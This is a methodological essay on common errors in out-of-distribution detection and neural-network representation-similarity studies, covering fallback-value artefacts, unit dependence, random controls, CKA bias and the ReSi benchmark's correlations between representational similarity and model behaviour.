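Sometimes the way researchers compute a measurement creates an apparent link between geometry and unfamiliarity. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that uses distances to the average activations of token categories. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.97. But only about 500 common tokens had precomputed distances. Every other token received a fallback value, and the OOD documents contained more of these other tokens.

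For example, if real distances average 1 in every document and the fallback is 3, a document scores 1.4 when 20% of its tokens need the fallback and 1.8 when 40% do. When Abrahao scored only the tokens with real distances, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.45, so the OOD documents tended to look more familiar than the ID ones. Changing only the fallback moved the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.97.

He found this error and two others in an earlier version of his paper, which he withdrew before review, and found a fourth while preparing the new one. These errors suggest several checks for any study of norms and distances. The simplest is to repeat the analysis using only inputs with real measurements and report how the result varies with any fallback value.

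Comparisons between models shouldn't depend on units. The withdrawn version reported that a measure of clustering improved 145-fold with model size. The measure had units of inverse squared length, and the difference in width between the smallest and largest models (512 and 4,096 entries) accounted for a factor of 64. With a dimensionless measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Raw distances also depend on width. Two random vectors whose entries have variance 1 are about 32 apart with 512 entries and 91 apart with 4,096. Ratios to in-distribution values and shares of the total variance avoid this problem.

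Researchers should also check that their result could have come out differently. If we subtract the average from K vectors and the resulting vectors have equal norms, their mean pairwise cosine is always −1/(K − 1), because they add up to zero. Abrahao had interpreted a mean cosine of about −0.10 among ten categories as a sign of neural collapse, which predicts −0.11, but random groupings came at least as close to that value. For 50 prompts, the mean would be about −0.02 whether or not the prompts were familiar, so the spread of the cosines is more informative.

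Random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real data provide another control. In one test, learned groups of tokens were 20 to 31 times tighter than shuffled groups, but the random points gave ratios of 12 to 25, so a high ratio alone is not strong evidence of linguistic structure. A study that attributes a gap in distances to classes or meaning should therefore repeat the calculation on such points. Real clusters also contribute to the covariance, which makes the control strict, and the excess over it is a lower bound on the learned structure.

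Researchers who compare several versions of a model should confirm that the versions differ. Abrahao measured eight supposed training checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, got a flat line, and discovered that all eight contained the final weights. An experiment that deletes or rescales layers could fail in the same way if the change never took effect.

Small samples are a separate problem for CKA. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), CKA between unrelated random representations can approach 1 when activations have many more entries than there are inputs. Random activations are then nearly at right angles to one another, so K and L both consist mostly of similar diagonal entries and look alike even though the representations are unrelated. Debiased CKA removes most of this effect. Average norms and pairwise distances don't have this bias.

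### Whether unfamiliarity is the right target

Li and colleagues would object that even a detector that passes all these checks measures the wrong thing. They point out that a better description of the ID data can make a worse detector, in addition to the problem of overlap between dogs and cats. Suppose ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, OOD values follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, and a detector scores each value by its distance from a chosen point. If that point is the ID mean, the AUROC is 0.855. A point far below the mean gives 0.921, because the score then rises with the value and OOD values tend to be higher. But if the OOD mean were −2, the same point would give 0.079.

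They found a similar conflict in a ResNet-50. They fitted a Gaussian to each class's activations, then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the Gaussians described ID activations less well, but OOD detection steadily improved. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD depend on p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and ID data help us estimate only the denominator.

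Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Training a ResNet-18 to be uncertain about a sample of outliers helped it detect most sets of new classes, but reduced its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes by over 10%. Adding an "other" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in it. For instance, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Scaling up improved detection only slowly. Even with activations from a very large DINOv2 model, a linear classifier trained on both ImageNet photographs and new classes had an AUROC more than five points below perfect.

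They call this last error irreducible, which is too strong, because it is only the error of a linear classifier on one layer. Mahalanobis distance is quadratic in the activations, so it could in principle do better, and so could a detector that also used earlier layers. In their tests, however, the best of six standard detectors was always worse than the linear classifier.

They propose instead to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This requires an assumption about that distribution, and their experiment with cups and skyscrapers shows how easily such an assumption can fail. Another detector doesn't avoid this problem if it uses only ID data. But a detector can still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as sending images with unusual activations to a person for review, provided nobody treats its acceptance of an image as proof that the image is familiar.

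Li and colleagues also question whether we should want a covariate shift to look unusual. A network that recognises drawn magpies as well as photographed ones may do so by giving both the same activations. The OOD profile would then match the ID profile because the network handles the shift well, whereas the profile for dogs would match because the network can't tell them from cats. For covariate shift, they would often prefer a model that copes with unfamiliar inputs to one that flags them. The two goals are compatible in practice, since an operator whose cameras start working at night needs to know about the change until the model can handle it.

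### Similar representations and similar outputs

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 similarity measures to see how often similar geometry goes with similar behaviour in trained networks, which counterexamples can't show. Two of its six tests used ten networks trained identically except for their random seeds. For each pair, the researchers measured how similar the last hidden layers were, then correlated this with how close the two networks were in accuracy and in their predicted probabilities on individual inputs.

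The table shows four of the measures. The three values in each cell are for a network trained on graphs, BERT trained on film reviews and a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Positive values mean that more similar representations went with more similar behaviour.

| Measure | What it compares | Similar accuracy | Similar predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Pairwise distances | 0.42, −0.10, 0.31 | 0.43, 0.51, 0.26 |
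| CKA | Pairwise inner products | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 |
| Jaccard similarity | Nearest neighbours | 0.28, 0.17, −0.11 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.36 |
| Magnitude difference | Size of activations | −0.17, −0.13, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.11, −0.38 |

Distances and inner products were moderately related to predictions but only weakly and inconsistently to accuracy. No measure's correlation with accuracy exceeded 0.42 in these three examples. This may be partly because networks that differ only in their seeds usually have similar accuracies, which leaves little variation to explain.

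Activation size was among the least informative measures. Among ResNet-18 networks, those with more similar activation sizes made less similar predictions. But activation size perfectly separated image networks by how many of their training labels were random, so it can reveal something about how a network was trained even when it is a poor guide to its predictions.

Removing scale can also change the results of other measures. Klabunde and colleagues tested Procrustes distance with and without normalising the overall size of each representation. On graphs, its correlation with the similarity of models' predictions was 0.63 with normalisation and −0.18 without it. In BERT, normalisation lowered the correlation from 0.49 to 0.40.

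Networks can also solve the same tasks with representations that look different. Lampinen and colleagues found that when networks were trained on the same hard tasks, their representations looked less like one another than like those of networks trained only on easier tasks with the same inputs. Networks can often represent hard features in several different ways, but they tend to represent easy ones in equivalent ways.

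Model stitching tests function more directly by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained layer, and checking whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that CKA can differ substantially from the similarity measured by stitching. That comparison used images generated so that the first network represents them in the same way as ordinary test images.

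Most of these comparisons use familiar data. In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) found that the similarity between two networks changes on OOD data, but that relative comparisons, such as whether network A is more similar to network B than network C is, change little for reasonable datasets. An earlier survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), also describes evidence that ID similarity correlates with OOD similarity. This stability makes the measures more useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't show that the networks are accurate on OOD data, since two networks that make the same mistakes could have similar representations.

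Unlike any of these, a profile compares two sets of inputs in one network. The closest evidence comes from Xie, Wei and colleagues, whose network differed widely in accuracy between two corrupted test sets that were almost equally far from the training data.
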